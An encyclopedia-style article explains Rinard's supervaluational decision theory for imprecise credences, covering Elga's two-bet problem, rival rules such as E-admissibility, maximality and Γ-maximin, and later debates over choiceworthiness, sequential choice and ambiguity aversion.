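# Rinard's supervaluational decision theory for imprecise probabilities

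## How can someone choose without exact probabilities?

The philosopher Susanna Rinard's supervaluational decision theory, set out in her 2015 paper "A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities", explains how people can choose rationally when no exact probabilities capture their beliefs. Its central idea, taken from the study of vague language, is that when a person's probabilities are inexact, it may be indeterminate whether an act is permissible. Philosophers disagree about whether rational people must have an exact degree of confidence in everything they consider. Those who deny this need to explain how people without exact degrees of confidence should act, and in 2010 Adam Elga argued that no acceptable explanation exists. Rinard's theory is one of several replies.

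### Beliefs without exact numbers

A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). On the orthodox view a rational person's credences form a single probability function, p, and the person chooses by expected value: multiply each possible payoff of an act by its probability, then add up the results. If f(s) is what act f pays in state s,

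EV(f, p) = Σ p(s) × f(s), summing over all the states s.

Take a bet that pays $50 if it rains and costs $4 if it does not. For someone whose credence in rain is 0.2, it is worth 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 4 = 6.8 dollars. Turning it down is worth 0, so she should take it. (The people in these examples care only about money and value every dollar equally.)

Some evidence supports an exact credence. If a biased coin has landed heads in 83% of several thousand tosses, with no pattern in the results, one's credence in heads next time should be very close to 0.83. But Adam Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, also describes a stranger who walks up and starts pulling things out of a bag: a regular tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish, and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How confident should one be that the next object will be toothpaste? Nobody has statistics on what such people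 carry, and the case has no symmetry that would justify dividing one's confidence evenly. Thinking faster would not help, because there is too little evidence. Isaac Levi, James Joyce and others conclude that the proper response to evidence like this is to have no exact credence.

Supporters of imprecise probabilities represent a person's beliefs by a set of probability functions, which Bas van Fraassen called the representor. It contains the functions that the evidence does not exclude, so one might give a proposition a probability of 0.1, another 0.8, and others the values in between. *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares the set to a committee whose members each have exact opinions and which as a whole represents one person's beliefs. People often report only the range, here [0.1, 0.8], for brevity, but this omits some of the information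 in the set. In *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, Seamus Bradley (2019) points out that someone with no evidence about a proposition has the range [0, 1] for both it and its negation. These ranges do not show that any function giving the proposition 0.3 must give its negation 0.7.

Each function in the representor gives every act an expected value, but the act with the highest expected value can differ from one function to the next. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes 2007) gives an example in which a coin's probability of heads lies somewhere between 0.28 and 0.7. One of the available bets pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails, another pays nothing on heads and 4 on tails, and a third pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. The tails bet has the highest expected value if the probability of heads is below 0.4, the mixed bet if it is between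 0.4 and 2/3, and the heads bet if it is above 2/3. Maximizing expected value therefore doesn't determine which bet to choose unless someone singles out one function, and the evidence gives no reason to do that. This differs from an ordinary tie, which an extra penny on one option would break. If the heads bet paid an extra penny, the tails bet would still have a higher expected value than the heads bet under the functions that make heads unlikely.

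### Three rules for a set of functions

Several rules extend expected-value maximization to a whole representor, P. In the formulas below, f is the act being assessed and g is any available alternative.

E-admissibility, which Levi developed, permits exactly the acts that are best, or tie for best, under at least one function in the representor:

f is permissible ⇔ there is a p in P such that, for every g, EV(f, p) ≥ EV(g, p).

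Maximality, a rule that owes its name to Peter Walley though others had studied it before under different names, permits an act unless one single alternative has higher expected value under every function:

f is permissible ⇔ for every g, there is a p in P such that EV(f, p) ≥ EV(g, p).

Γ-maximin (read "gamma-maximin") requires the act whose lowest expected value across the representor is highest:

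f is permissible ⇔ for every g, min EV(f, p) ≥ min EV(g, p), where each minimum is over all p in P.

The formulas for E-admissibility and maximality differ only in the order of "there is" and "for every". With two acts to choose from, the rules always permit the same acts, but with three they can differ. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, gives an example, which can be adapted to weather. Suppose that the probability of rain lies between 0.25 and 0.75, and that someone may take one of three tickets: one pays 1 if it rains, one pays 1 if it stays dry, and one pays 0.4 regardless. Γ-maximin requires the sure 0.4, because each weather ticket could be worth as little as 0.25. E-admissibility forbids the sure ticket, because under every probability function at least one weather ticket is worth 0.5 or more.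 Maximality permits all three. Neither weather ticket beats the sure one under every function, because the rain ticket is worth less than 0.4 when the probability of rain is below 0.4, and the dry ticket is worth less than 0.4 when that probability is above 0.6.

### Elga's two bets

Elga's argument uses a problem that looks too easy to cause trouble. Let H be some proposition, say that it will rain tomorrow, and suppose that a woman's credence in H is [0.1, 0.8]. A bookmaker tells her that he will offer her two bets, one right after the other:

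- Bet A: she loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B: she wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

She knows all of this in advance, and she knows that between the two offers she will learn nothing about H and will not change her mind about it. If p is the probability of H, Bet A is worth −10p + 15(1 − p) = 15 − 25p, and Bet B is worth 15p − 10(1 − p) = 25p − 10. Together they are worth exactly $5, because one must win $15 and the other must lose $10.

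| Probability of H | Bet A alone | Bet B alone | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.5 | −7.5 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −5 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

Bet A is worth taking when p is below 0.6, and Bet B when p is above 0.4. Every number is below 0.6 or above 0.4, so a person with an exact credence always takes at least one of the bets. She need not take both, because at p = 0.1, for instance, Bet A alone is worth more than the pair.

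When each bet is considered separately, Γ-maximin requires the woman to refuse both, because Bet A has a lowest expected value of −5 and Bet B of −7.5, while refusing has a value of 0 under every function. E-admissibility and maximality are more lenient, but they still permit her to refuse both. Refusing Bet A is best under the functions that give H a probability above 0.6, and refusing Bet B is best under those that give H a probability below 0.4. Neither rule requires her to use the same function for both bets.

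Yet if she refuses both bets, she gets nothing, when she could have had $5 whether or not H is true, and she knew this before she made her first choice. No opinion about H could make that sensible. Elga assumes that a perfectly rational person would accept at least one of the bets. He admits that he has no further argument for this premise beyond asking the reader to imagine someone who cares only about money and still refuses both.

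The premise is plausible, but it does not follow from the principle that one should never choose an act when another available act is certain to pay more. Jake Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, observes that the woman never gets to choose between "both" and "neither". In a single choice among all four combinations, each of the three rules would exclude "neither", since "both" beats it by 5 under every function. The problem arises only because she makes two separate choices, and some philosophers deny that it is a problem. Levi saw that his theory can allow the double refusal and accepted this, because he thought a rational person has no duty to optimize by the same function on separate occasions. Bradley and Katie Steele argue more cautiously in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014) that a rule is defective if it requires people to forgo the sure gain,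 but not if it merely permits them to. By that standard, E-admissibility and maximality would not be defective. But accepting the standard means accepting that a person who fully understands the arrangement can give up a certain five dollars without making a mistake.

Before Elga's paper, Peter Hammond raised a very similar difficulty for E-admissibility in *Orderly Decision Theory* (1988), and in outline his version is harder to escape. Someone who faces Elga's bets can avoid trouble by accepting Bet A, because keeping A alone and adding B are each best under some probability function. In Hammond's problem, whichever option a person takes first, she may still complete a sequence of choices that is best under none.

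### Elga's case against every rule

Elga calls the rules that allow the double refusal permissive. He argued that both these rules and the alternatives fail, and concluded that perfectly rational people have exact credences.

One alternative is a strict rule, which turns an imprecise credence into exact betting odds. Under the midpoint rule, for example, a person with the credence [0.1, 0.8] evaluates bets as though her credence were 0.45. A ticket that pays $100 if the stranger's next object is toothpaste would then be worth exactly $45 to her. But her credence is imprecise because the evidence about the bag supports no exact number. If the evidence cannot support a credence of 0.45, it is hard to see how it could support a price of $45.

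The defender of imprecision needs a rule that forbids refusing both bets but leaves Bet B optional when it is offered alone. Elga could think of three candidates, which he calls global rules, and all of them take into account more than the single choice.

On the narrowing proposal, acting makes one's beliefs more precise. When the woman refuses Bet A, her credence in H narrows from [0.1, 0.8] to [0.6, 0.8], and within that range Bet B is clearly worth taking. Elga objects that her evidence about H has not changed. The proposal would also imply that someone unsure about the rain should become confident of rain if he puts on a poncho, or of dry weather if he puts on a suede jacket, even though his choice of coat is no evidence about the weather.

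On the planning proposal, refusing Bet A leaves the agent's beliefs unchanged, but in refusing it she forms a plan to accept Bet B, and rationality requires her to carry it out. Elga objects with the example of Sally, who cares only about money and has a very imprecise credence in rain. In one case, Sally has just refused Bet A and is now offered Bet B. In another, she is only ever offered Bet B. Her beliefs about rain and what she stands to win or lose by accepting Bet B are the same in both cases. Elga argues that because the choices are alike in every respect that matters to her, rationality cannot forbid her to refuse Bet B in the first case and permit it in the second, which is what the planning proposal implies. Her broken plan would be a relevant difference only if she minded breaking plans, and she cares only about money. Elga finds a bare rule against breaking plans no more credible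 than a bare rule against breaking mirrors. He acknowledges that defenders of "resolute choice" disagree, arguing that people who keep to their plans sometimes satisfy their desires better than people who do not.

On the sequence proposal, refusing either bet is permissible by itself, but refusing both is not. Elga raises the same objection here. Once Sally has refused Bet A, refusing Bet B would complete an irrational sequence and make her less than perfectly rational, whereas refusing Bet B when it is offered alone would not. Her earlier refusal therefore changes what she is rationally required to do, even though it changes nothing she cares about. The objection's force depends on whether rational requirements can apply to a series of choices as well as to each choice in it. Elga assumes that they cannot in Sally's case, but a defender of the sequence proposal can reject that assumption.

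### Γ-maximin with foresight

Elga had counted Γ-maximin among the rules that let a person refuse both bets, and it requires her to refuse both if she judges each bet separately. But she knows that both are coming. Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, and Chandler defended the rule against Elga, and Teddy Seidenfeld had made closely related points to him in correspondence. Their reply uses backward induction, working out the last choice first and then reasoning back to the start.

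If the woman has already accepted Bet A, Γ-maximin requires her to accept Bet B, because the two bets together guarantee her $5, while Bet A alone has a lowest expected value of −$5. If she has refused Bet A, she must also refuse Bet B, because its lowest expected value is −$7.50, against $0 for refusing. She can foresee all this, so her first choice is effectively between taking both bets, worth $5, and taking neither, worth $0. She therefore accepts Bet A and then Bet B. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga concedes that Γ-maximin escapes his criticisms.

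Γ-maximin also avoids the objection from Sally's case. Someone who follows the rule and has refused Bet A will refuse Bet B, just as she would if it were the only bet offered. Her attitude to Bet B changes only if she already holds Bet A, and then she has a good reason, because Bet B now removes a risk instead of creating one.

Chandler proves that a person will take at least one bet whatever her range of probabilities for H, not only when it is [0.1, 0.8]. Let a be the lowest probability that any function in her representor gives to H. If a is above 0.4, Bet B has a positive lowest expected value, so she would take Bet B if she had refused Bet A. If a is 0.4 or below, refusing Bet A has a lowest expected value of at most 0. Accepting Bet A has a lowest expected value of at least 5, because she will then either take Bet B too or, if Bet A alone has a higher lowest expected value, keep only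 Bet A. The proof assumes that she is certain she will choose rationally later, will remember what she chose, and will have the same credence in H.

This reply doesn't work for E-admissibility or maximality, because they leave the choice about Bet B open and so the woman can't foresee a definite choice. Suppose she thinks she is just as likely to take Bet B whether or not she accepts Bet A. Then Bet B adds the same expected value to accepting Bet A as to refusing it, and refusing Bet A is still best under every function that puts H above 0.6. When she is offered Bet B, refusing it is best under every function that puts H below 0.4. These rules therefore permit her to refuse both bets and leave with nothing, even if she thinks ahead.

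Anna Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, objects to the assumption that the woman can foresee her own choices. Mahtani thinks that a person with an imprecise credence characteristically wavers. Offered a ticket for 45 cents that pays a dollar if it rains in London on a distant date, such a person might buy or decline on a whim, and could easily have done the opposite with the same evidence and desires. Once the woman has refused Bet A, taking Bet B is like paying 40 cents for a ticket like that, and 0.4 is well inside her range of probabilities, so she cannot predict what she will do. Advocates of Γ-maximin can answer that the rule describes how an ideal agent would choose, and that an ideal agent does not waver. Mahtani replies that if the rule settles the woman's choices that firmly, it misdescribes the people whose uncertainty it was meant to fit.

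Γ-maximin has other problems. Elga notes in an erratum that it sometimes requires a person to pay to avoid relevant information. Bradley thinks the deeper problem is that it ranks every act against every other, when one reason for adopting imprecise credences was to let a person suspend judgment about which of two acts is better. Sarah Moss, Rohan Sud and Rinard have each proposed another rule that avoids the double refusal. Under Rinard's rule, it is indeterminate whether the woman may refuse either bet but determinate that she may not refuse both.

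## What does Rinard's rule say, and how does it differ from its rivals?

On Rinard's theory, the woman may not refuse both of Elga's bets, but there is no particular bet that she determinately may not refuse. This can look strange, and the explanation comes from supervaluationism, a theory of vague words such as "tall" and "bald".

### Vague words

No exact height separates tall people from people who are not. According to supervaluationism, there are many acceptable ways of drawing the line, each a precisification of "tall". A sentence is determinately true if it is true on every precisification and determinately false if it is false on every one. Otherwise it is indeterminate whether the sentence is true. Karge (2021), in *A Modified Supervaluationist Framework for Decision-Making*, follows Rinard in using "tall" as the example, and supposes that any cutoff between 160 and 200 centimetres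 is acceptable. Someone who is 220 centimetres tall is then determinately tall. It is indeterminate whether Ann, at 170 centimetres, is tall, because some acceptable cutoffs are below her height and others are above it.

A sentence can be determinately true even if none of its parts is. If Ann is a borderline case, "Ann is tall or Ann is not tall" is still determinately true, because it is true wherever the cutoff lies, but neither half is determinately true. Similarly, it can be determinately true that something of a certain kind exists, even if no particular thing is determinately of that kind. Mahtani gives the example of baldness in *Vagueness and Imprecise Credence*. It is determinately true that there is some number of hairs such that a person with that many is bald and a person with one more is not, since every precisification draws the line somewhere. But different precisifications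 draw it in different places, so this is not determinately true of any particular number.

Sentences with "and" can behave in the opposite way. Suppose that Ben is 175 centimetres tall, and consider "Ann is tall and Ben is not". Each half is indeterminate. But the first half is true only if the cutoff is at or below 170, and the second only if it is above 175. No cutoff makes both true, so the whole sentence is determinately false. Elga's two refusals have the same structure.

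### From inexact beliefs to inexact permissions

Rinard applied supervaluationism to beliefs in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* (2013), two years before publishing the decision theory. Each function in a person's representor is one precisification of her beliefs. A claim about her beliefs is true according to a function if it would be true were that function alone the correct representation of her beliefs. The claim is determinately true if it is true according to every function in the representor.

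Rinard's example is the proposition that she will someday find a four-leafed clover. She is more confident that a fair coin will land heads than that she will find one, so every function in her representor gives finding one a probability below 0.5. She is also more confident that she will find one than that pigs fly, so every function gives finding one a higher probability than pigs flying. These comparisons are determinate, but no number is determinately her credence, and it is indeterminate whether her credence is 0.09992, 0.1 or 0.10001. Rinard listed van Fraassen, Alan Hájek and Joyce among the philosophers who already accepted this reading of the representor.

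In *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities*, Rinard extends the same treatment from claims about what a person believes to claims about what she may do. An act is permissible according to a function if no alternative has a higher expected value under that function, which is the orthodox rule for someone with exact credences.

Elga's Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if H is false. Someone whose credence in H was exactly 0.2 would value the bet at $10 and have to accept it, while someone whose credence was exactly 0.7 would value it at −$2.50 and have to refuse it. The representor of the woman in Elga's example contains some functions on which she must accept the bet and others on which she must refuse it, so on Rinard's rule it is indeterminate whether she may accept it.

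In the same notation as the rival rules, the verdicts are:

f is determinately permissible ⇔ for every p in P and every g, EV(f, p) ≥ EV(g, p).

f is determinately impermissible ⇔ for every p in P, there is a g such that EV(g, p) > EV(f, p).

If f has the highest expected value, or ties for it, under some functions but not all, then f is indeterminately permissible, meaning that it is indeterminate whether f is permissible.

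Claims about what a person must do work in the same way. An act is required according to a function if it alone has the highest expected value under that function. It is determinately required if this holds for every function in the representor. If the woman's credence in H were [0.1, 0.5], accepting Bet A would be determinately required, because it would have an expected value of at least $2.50 under every function. With her actual credence of [0.1, 0.8], it is indeterminate whether she must accept it.

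This derivation keeps the orthodox principle, "choose an act with the highest expected value". E-admissibility, maximality and Γ-maximin each replace it with a new principle that refers to the whole set of functions. On Rinard's theory, the orthodox principle is true according to every function, and any indeterminacy is about which acts satisfy it. Mahtani describes a closely related theory, on which the word "credence" is vague and each way of making the language precise gives everyone exact credences. Her "simple decision theory" also keeps the orthodox principle, and it classifies acts as Rinard's does.

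### Must every act be either permissible or impermissible?

The three rival rules sort all available acts into permissible and impermissible ones. Rinard thinks philosophers overlooked the supervaluational theory partly because everyone in the debate assumed that an acceptable decision theory had to do this. Rinard rejects that assumption because of the supervaluationist reading of the representor. If a person's confidence can be indeterminate, and what she may do depends on it, then what she may do can also be indeterminate.

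Philosophers have reached similar conclusions without thinking about credences. *Indeterminate permissibility and choiceworthy options* (Bales 2017) recounts an example from Tom Dougherty. Morality permits someone to save a friend instead of a few strangers, but not instead of very many. Dougherty infers that for some number in between, it is indeterminate whether saving the friend is permissible. If moral permissibility can be indeterminate, we should expect that rational permissibility can be too.

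Rinard's theory keeps the principle that every act is either permissible or impermissible. According to each function, refusing Bet A is one or the other, so "refusing Bet A is either permissible or impermissible" is determinately true, just like "Ann is tall or Ann is not tall". The theory does give up the further requirement that one of the two verdicts be determinately correct.

The argument depends heavily on what the representor represents. Mahtani holds that it is vague what a person's credence is. She contrasts this with the usual view among those who favour imprecise probabilities, which is that the orthodox picture is false and a set of functions represents a person's state of belief precisely. On the usual view, a person with an imprecise credence is in a definite state that differs from having any exact credence, so it is less clear why the choices of people with exact credences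 should determine what that person may do. Someone who takes this view could accept representors and still see no reason to adopt Rinard's rule.

### The answer to Elga

Bet A is worth taking when the probability of H is below 0.6, and Bet B when it is above 0.4. Lennertz (2022), in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, spells out what this means for refusing them, and the functions in the woman's representor fall into three groups:

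| Probability of H | Refusing Bet A | Refusing Bet B | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.1 to just below 0.4 | impermissible | permissible | Bet A alone |
| Between 0.4 and 0.6 | impermissible | impermissible | both bets |
| From just above 0.6 to 0.8 | permissible | impermissible | Bet B alone |

At exactly 0.4 she must accept Bet A but may accept or refuse Bet B. At exactly 0.6 she must accept Bet B but may accept or refuse Bet A.

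Each refusal is permissible according to some functions and impermissible according to others, so it is indeterminate whether it is permissible. But refusing both bets is impermissible according to every function, as Bradley explains in his account of Rinard's answer, so it is determinately impermissible. As in the case of Ann and Ben, each half of "she may refuse Bet A and she may refuse Bet B" is indeterminate, but the whole is determinately false. It is also determinately true that she must accept Bet A or must accept Bet B, though neither is determinately required.

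Under E-admissibility, "she may refuse Bet A" and "she may refuse Bet B" are both true, so the woman may refuse both. On Rinard's theory, neither is determinately true, and a claim about both refusals has to be assessed by one probability function at a time, just as a sentence that uses "tall" twice has to be assessed by one cutoff at a time. Levi did not require this consistency across separate choices, but for a supervaluationist it is part of what it means to assess a vague claim.

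However, the woman makes her two choices at different times. Mahtani points out that a representor describes one person at one moment, so comparing a person's beliefs at two times requires some way of matching the functions in the earlier set with those in the later one. In Elga's case, each function matches itself because the woman's opinion about H stays the same. If she learned something between the two choices, the natural match for each function would be the result of updating it on the new evidence.

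Rinard's rule also gives the verdict Elga demanded in Sally's case: her earlier refusal of Bet A does not change whether she may refuse Bet B. If p is the probability of H, accepting Bet B changes Sally's expected winnings by 25p − 10, whether she has refused Bet A, accepted it, or never heard of it. Each function's verdict on refusing Bet B is therefore the same in all three situations, and in each it is indeterminate whether she may refuse.

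Her earlier refusal still matters in one way. If Sally refuses only Bet B, it is indeterminate whether she has chosen impermissibly, but if she refuses both bets, it is determinate that she has done so at least once. Refusing Bet A was a mistake on functions below 0.4, refusing Bet B was a mistake on functions above 0.6, and both refusals were mistakes on functions between 0.4 and 0.6. Elga might see this as a weaker form of the fault he found in the sequence proposal, on which two permissible refusals make up an irrational sequence. But on Rinard's rule, if a function makes the pair of refusals wrong, it also makes at least one of them wrong, and that refusal would still be wrong on that function if it were the only choice Sally faced.

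### One choice with three options

Elga's bets separate Rinard's rule from E-admissibility because they involve two choices. A single choice among three options separates Rinard's rule from Γ-maximin and maximality. Suppose a person with credence [0.1, 0.8] in H can choose a bet that pays 10 if H is true, a bet that pays 10 if H is false, or a sure payment of 4. If p is the probability of H, the bet on H is worth 10p, which ranges from 1 to 8, and the bet against H is worth 10(1 − p), which ranges from 9 down to 2.

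| Rule | Bet on H | Bet against H | Sure 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Γ-maximin | impermissible | impermissible | required |
| Maximality | permissible | permissible | permissible |
| E-admissibility | permissible | permissible | impermissible |
| Rinard's rule | indeterminately permissible | indeterminately permissible | determinately impermissible |

The three rival rules give the same verdicts here as for the weather tickets, and for the same reasons. The sure payment has the highest minimum, and neither bet beats it under every function. Whatever p is, at least one of the bets is worth 5 or more, so the sure payment is never best. E-admissibility therefore excludes it, and Rinard's rule makes it determinately impermissible. Each bet is best under only some functions, the bet on H when p is 0.5 or more and the bet against H when p is 0.5 or less.

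The disagreement about the sure option depends on how much it pays. If it paid less than 2, maximality would also exclude it, because the bet against H would be better under every function. If it pays at least 2 but less than 5, maximality permits it, while E-admissibility and Rinard's rule do not. At 5, it is indeterminately permissible under Rinard's rule, because it ties with both bets when p is 0.5. At 9 or more, it is determinately permissible, because no function values either bet above 9.

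Rinard's rule does not exclude every compromise between two bets. The mixed bet in Troffaes's coin example is best under some probability functions, so it is indeterminately permissible, like the bets on heads and on tails.

The sure payment of 4 also shows that two statements of Rinard's rule differ. Karge, citing the third page of Rinard's paper, writes that an act is determinately impermissible if some alternative has a higher expected value under every function. This is maximality's test for excluding an act. It requires a single alternative to be better under every function, whereas the formula given earlier allows different alternatives to be better under different functions. Any act that fails Karge's test is determinately impermissible under the earlier formula, but some acts that pass it are too. No single bet is better than the sure 4 under every function, so Karge's condition does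 not apply to it. The sure 4 is also not best under any function. Karge's definitions of determinately and indeterminately permissible acts require an act to be best under all or some of the functions, so none of his three definitions covers the sure 4.

Rinard's abstract uses a different condition: an act is determinately impermissible if it is "impermissible according to all" the functions. This rules out the sure 4, since every function favours one bet or the other over it. Bales applies the same condition to an option that comes second on each of two precisifications, behind a different option each time, and counts it as determinately impermissible. The two conditions agree about Elga's bets, because accepting both beats refusing both by $5 under every function, so either condition rules out refusing both. They also agree whenever there are only two acts. With three or more, comparing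 acts in pairs can fail to rule out an act that is never best, and Schervish and colleagues stress that E-admissibility does not work by pairwise comparison.

In a single choice, then, Rinard's rule and E-admissibility exclude the same acts, those that are best under no function, but they describe the remaining acts differently. Suppose the same person can pay 8 for a ticket that pays 10 if H is true. The ticket is worth buying only if her credence in H is at least 0.8. Declining is therefore better under every function except the one that assigns H 0.8, under which buying and declining tie. E-admissibility permits both acts without distinguishing between them. On Rinard's rule, declining is determinately permissible, while buying is only indeterminately permissible.

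Rinard's rule differs further from E-admissibility when no act is determinately permissible, as in the choice between the two bets and the sure 4. Under E-admissibility, the person may take either bet. On Rinard's rule, this is true only according to the functions that give H a probability of exactly 0.5. According to all the others, one bet is required and the other is impermissible. Similarly, Elga wanted a rule on which Bet B is optional when it is offered alone, but on Rinard's rule it is indeterminate whether the bet is optional, because accepting and refusing it are both permissible only if the probability of H is exactly 0.4. It is determinate that at least one available act is permissible, but no particular act is determinately permissible. Mahtani regards this as a problem for her own simple theory, because it seems that every choice should include at least one determinately rational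 act.

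## Does the rule guide choice, and does it allow for caution?

When no act is determinately permissible, Rinard's rule can leave a person without advice. For example, the woman who has just refused Bet A determinately may not refuse both bets, but it is still indeterminate whether she may refuse Bet B, the only choice she has left. In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams raises the same difficulty for morality, where people need guidance even when it is indeterminate what they ought to do.

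### Acting on an indeterminate verdict

Bales asks when an act is choiceworthy, meaning reasonable to choose. Determinately permissible acts seem choiceworthy and determinately impermissible ones do not, so the remaining question is about indeterminately permissible acts. One answer, which Bales finds implicit in Rinard's paper and calls Conservative, is that there is no fact of the matter about whether such an act is choiceworthy. This would follow if being choiceworthy is the same as being permissible. Another answer, which Bales calls Liberal and credits to Williams, lets people choose any indeterminately permissible act when no act is determinately permissible. Each such act is best, or ties for best, on some precisification, so a critic could fault the choice only by favoring the other precisifications over that one.

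Bales argues that both answers fail in a case with three options and two precisifications:

| Option | First precisification | Second precisification |
|---|---|---|
| O1 | best | worst |
| O2 | second | tied for best |
| O3 | worst | tied for best |

O3 is a bad choice, because O2 is better on the first precisification and just as good on the second. But O3 ties for best on the second, so it is indeterminately permissible. Conservative leaves its status open, while Liberal permits it because no option is best on both precisifications.

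In Bales's example, Alice is about to enter a machine, and it is indeterminate whether the person who comes out will be Alice. She can arrange for that person to receive $20,000, to receive $1, or to watch Alice's brother receive $100,000. Alice is glad when she sees her brother get money, but otherwise she would rather he stayed poor. If the person who comes out is Alice, she prefers the $100,000 for her brother to the $20,000, and the $20,000 to the $1. If it is someone else, she is indifferent between the $20,000 and the $1, and prefers either to her brother getting the $100,000. Choosing the $1 over the $20,000 would be absurd, but neither principle rules it out.

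The same thing can happen with credences. Suppose the woman must choose among taking Bet A, paying $8 for the ticket that pays $10 if H is true, and doing nothing. Buying the ticket ties with doing nothing when p, the probability of H, is exactly 0.8, and is worse than doing nothing under every other function, so she has no good reason to buy it. But the tie makes buying it indeterminately permissible. No option is determinately permissible, because Bet A is best when p is below 0.6 and doing nothing is best when p is above 0.6. Liberal therefore permits her to buy the ticket.

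Bales offers two repairs. Both exclude dominated acts, where one act dominates another if it is at least as good on every precisification and better on at least one. One repair, Modest, keeps Rinard's determinate verdicts and adds that an indeterminately permissible act is choiceworthy if and only if no act dominates it. This rules out O3, the $1 payment and the $8 ticket.

The other repair is for people who want to leave room for compromise. Suppose one precisification ranks O4 first, O5 second and O6 last, and another reverses the order. O5 is best on neither, so it is determinately impermissible, and Modest excludes it. But O5 is the only option that is never worst. People who are uncertain about the facts sometimes sensibly choose an act they know is not the best, because each act that might be best could also turn out terribly. If indeterminacy is like uncertainty, O5 could be a sensible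 choice for the same reason.

Permitting every undominated act would allow too much compromise, as Bales shows with Bertha, who cares only about herself and will enter the same kind of machine in a week. She can take $100 now, have $1,000 paid to the person who comes out, or take $50.01 now and have another $50.01 paid to that person. Neither alternative dominates this split, but compared with taking $100 now, it gains her two cents if she is the person who comes out and costs her $49.99 if she is not. Bales therefore proposes Cardinal Hedging, which adds up each act's value across the precisifications and selects the act with the highest total. The totals are $200, $1,000 and $150.03, so Cardinal Hedging rules out the split.

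Cardinal Hedging works badly for a representor, however. An act's expected value is linear in p, so its average over the range from 0.1 to 0.8, with equal weight everywhere, is its value at p = 0.45. The woman would have to bet as though her credence were 0.45, which is the midpoint rule that Elga rejected. She also couldn't choose a compromise act like O5, which is never best, because any act that is best at 0.45 is best under a function in her representor. Bales allows for unequal weights, but those would only replace 0.45 with another number in the range.

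Modest has the opposite problem. Nothing dominates refusing Bet A or refusing Bet B, so each refusal is choiceworthy. The woman could follow Modest at both steps and still give up a sure $5. The same is true of Liberal. Conservative avoids this loss, but only because it never classes either refusal as choiceworthy.

Bales suggests that defenders of Conservative could insist that there is no fact about whether O3 is choiceworthy, and that we dislike it only because people find undominated options more appealing. This reply is unattractive, because it makes the case against the $8 ticket a matter of taste. Rinard's theory allows a better answer. "Doing nothing is at least as good as buying the ticket" is true according to every function, and so is determinately true, while the reverse comparison is not. The woman therefore has a reason to prefer doing nothing even if it is indeterminate whether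 she may buy the ticket. She has no such reason in the case of Bet B, because accepting it is better according to some functions and refusing it is better according to others.

### Keeping later choices in line with earlier ones

One way to give her advice about Bet B is to let her earlier choice limit her later one. Williams (2014) develops a method for this in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*. Williams addresses indeterminate facts rather than thin evidence, but also represents the resulting state of mind by a set of probability functions, each paired with a way of valuing outcomes.

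In the central example, Alpha, who cares only about himself, is about to enter a machine like Alice's, and Omega is the person who will come out. A broker offers to take about $100 from Alpha now and pay Omega thousands later. This is an excellent investment if Omega is Alpha, but otherwise Alpha would do better to spend the money on a party. Williams wants to explain how Alpha could rationally invest on some occasions and decline on others in identical circumstances. Mahtani finds similar wavering in people with imprecise credences and uses it to argue against rules that depend on predicting one's own choices. Williams instead builds it into the theory, on which Alpha should choose at random, giving each option a chance equal to the share of precisifications that favour it.

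But then the broker returns and offers Alpha half the money if he cancels the deal. Cancelling is best if Omega is not Alpha. If Alpha invests and then cancels, he is $50 poorer on either precisification. This would happen a quarter of the time if he made each choice independently and with even chances. Elga's bets have the same structure. If equal stretches of the woman's range count equally, she would refuse Bet A with probability 2/7 and Bet B with probability 3/7. If she chose independently each time, she would refuse both about 12% of the time.

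Williams's solution is to keep a running score of precisifications. The score starts with all of them, and each act removes those on which it was impermissible. A later act is "dynamically permissible" if it is best on at least one precisification that remains. When the woman refuses Bet A, only the functions that assign H a probability from 0.6 to 0.8 remain, and on all of them she must accept Bet B. This resembles the narrowing proposal that Elga rejected, but it narrows the score and leaves her beliefs about H unchanged.

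A defender of Rinard could add such a score without changing the rule. It would still be indeterminate whether the woman may refuse Bet B, but she would get advice to accept it. A drawback is that Sally, who cares only about money, would get different advice about Bet B depending on whether she had already refused Bet A. Williams regards the score as a practical way of keeping a whole course of action permissible. But once Sally has refused Bet A, she can no longer get the sure $5, and it is unclear why she should still care about the score.

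### Preferring known odds

The dispute over O5 is about whether a person may play safe when her probabilities disagree. Many people do so when they bet, preferring bets with known probabilities to bets whose probabilities are not fully known. This preference is called ambiguity aversion. Bradley uses a problem that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961 to argue that Rinard's rule cannot make it rational.

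An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw a marble, put it back, and draw again. Before either draw, a person chooses between a red and a blue ticket for the first draw, and then between a "not blue" and a "not red" ticket for the second. The probability of blue, b, can be anything from 0 to 2/3.

| Ticket | Pays $1 if | Expected value | Lowest expected value |
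|---|---|---|---|
| Red | the first marble is red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Blue | the first marble is blue | b | 0 |
| Not blue | the second marble is not blue | 1 − b | 1/3 |
| Not red | the second marble is not red | 2/3 | 2/3 |

A cautious person chooses red and then "not red", the two tickets with known odds. Preferring red to blue requires b to be below 1/3. Preferring "not red" to "not blue" requires 1 − b to be below 2/3, so b must be above 1/3. No probability function supports both preferences. On Rinard's rule, each ticket alone is indeterminately permissible, but having both preferences is determinately impermissible, for the same reason that refusing both of Elga's bets is. Γ-maximin, applied to each choice separately, requires choosing the two cautious tickets.

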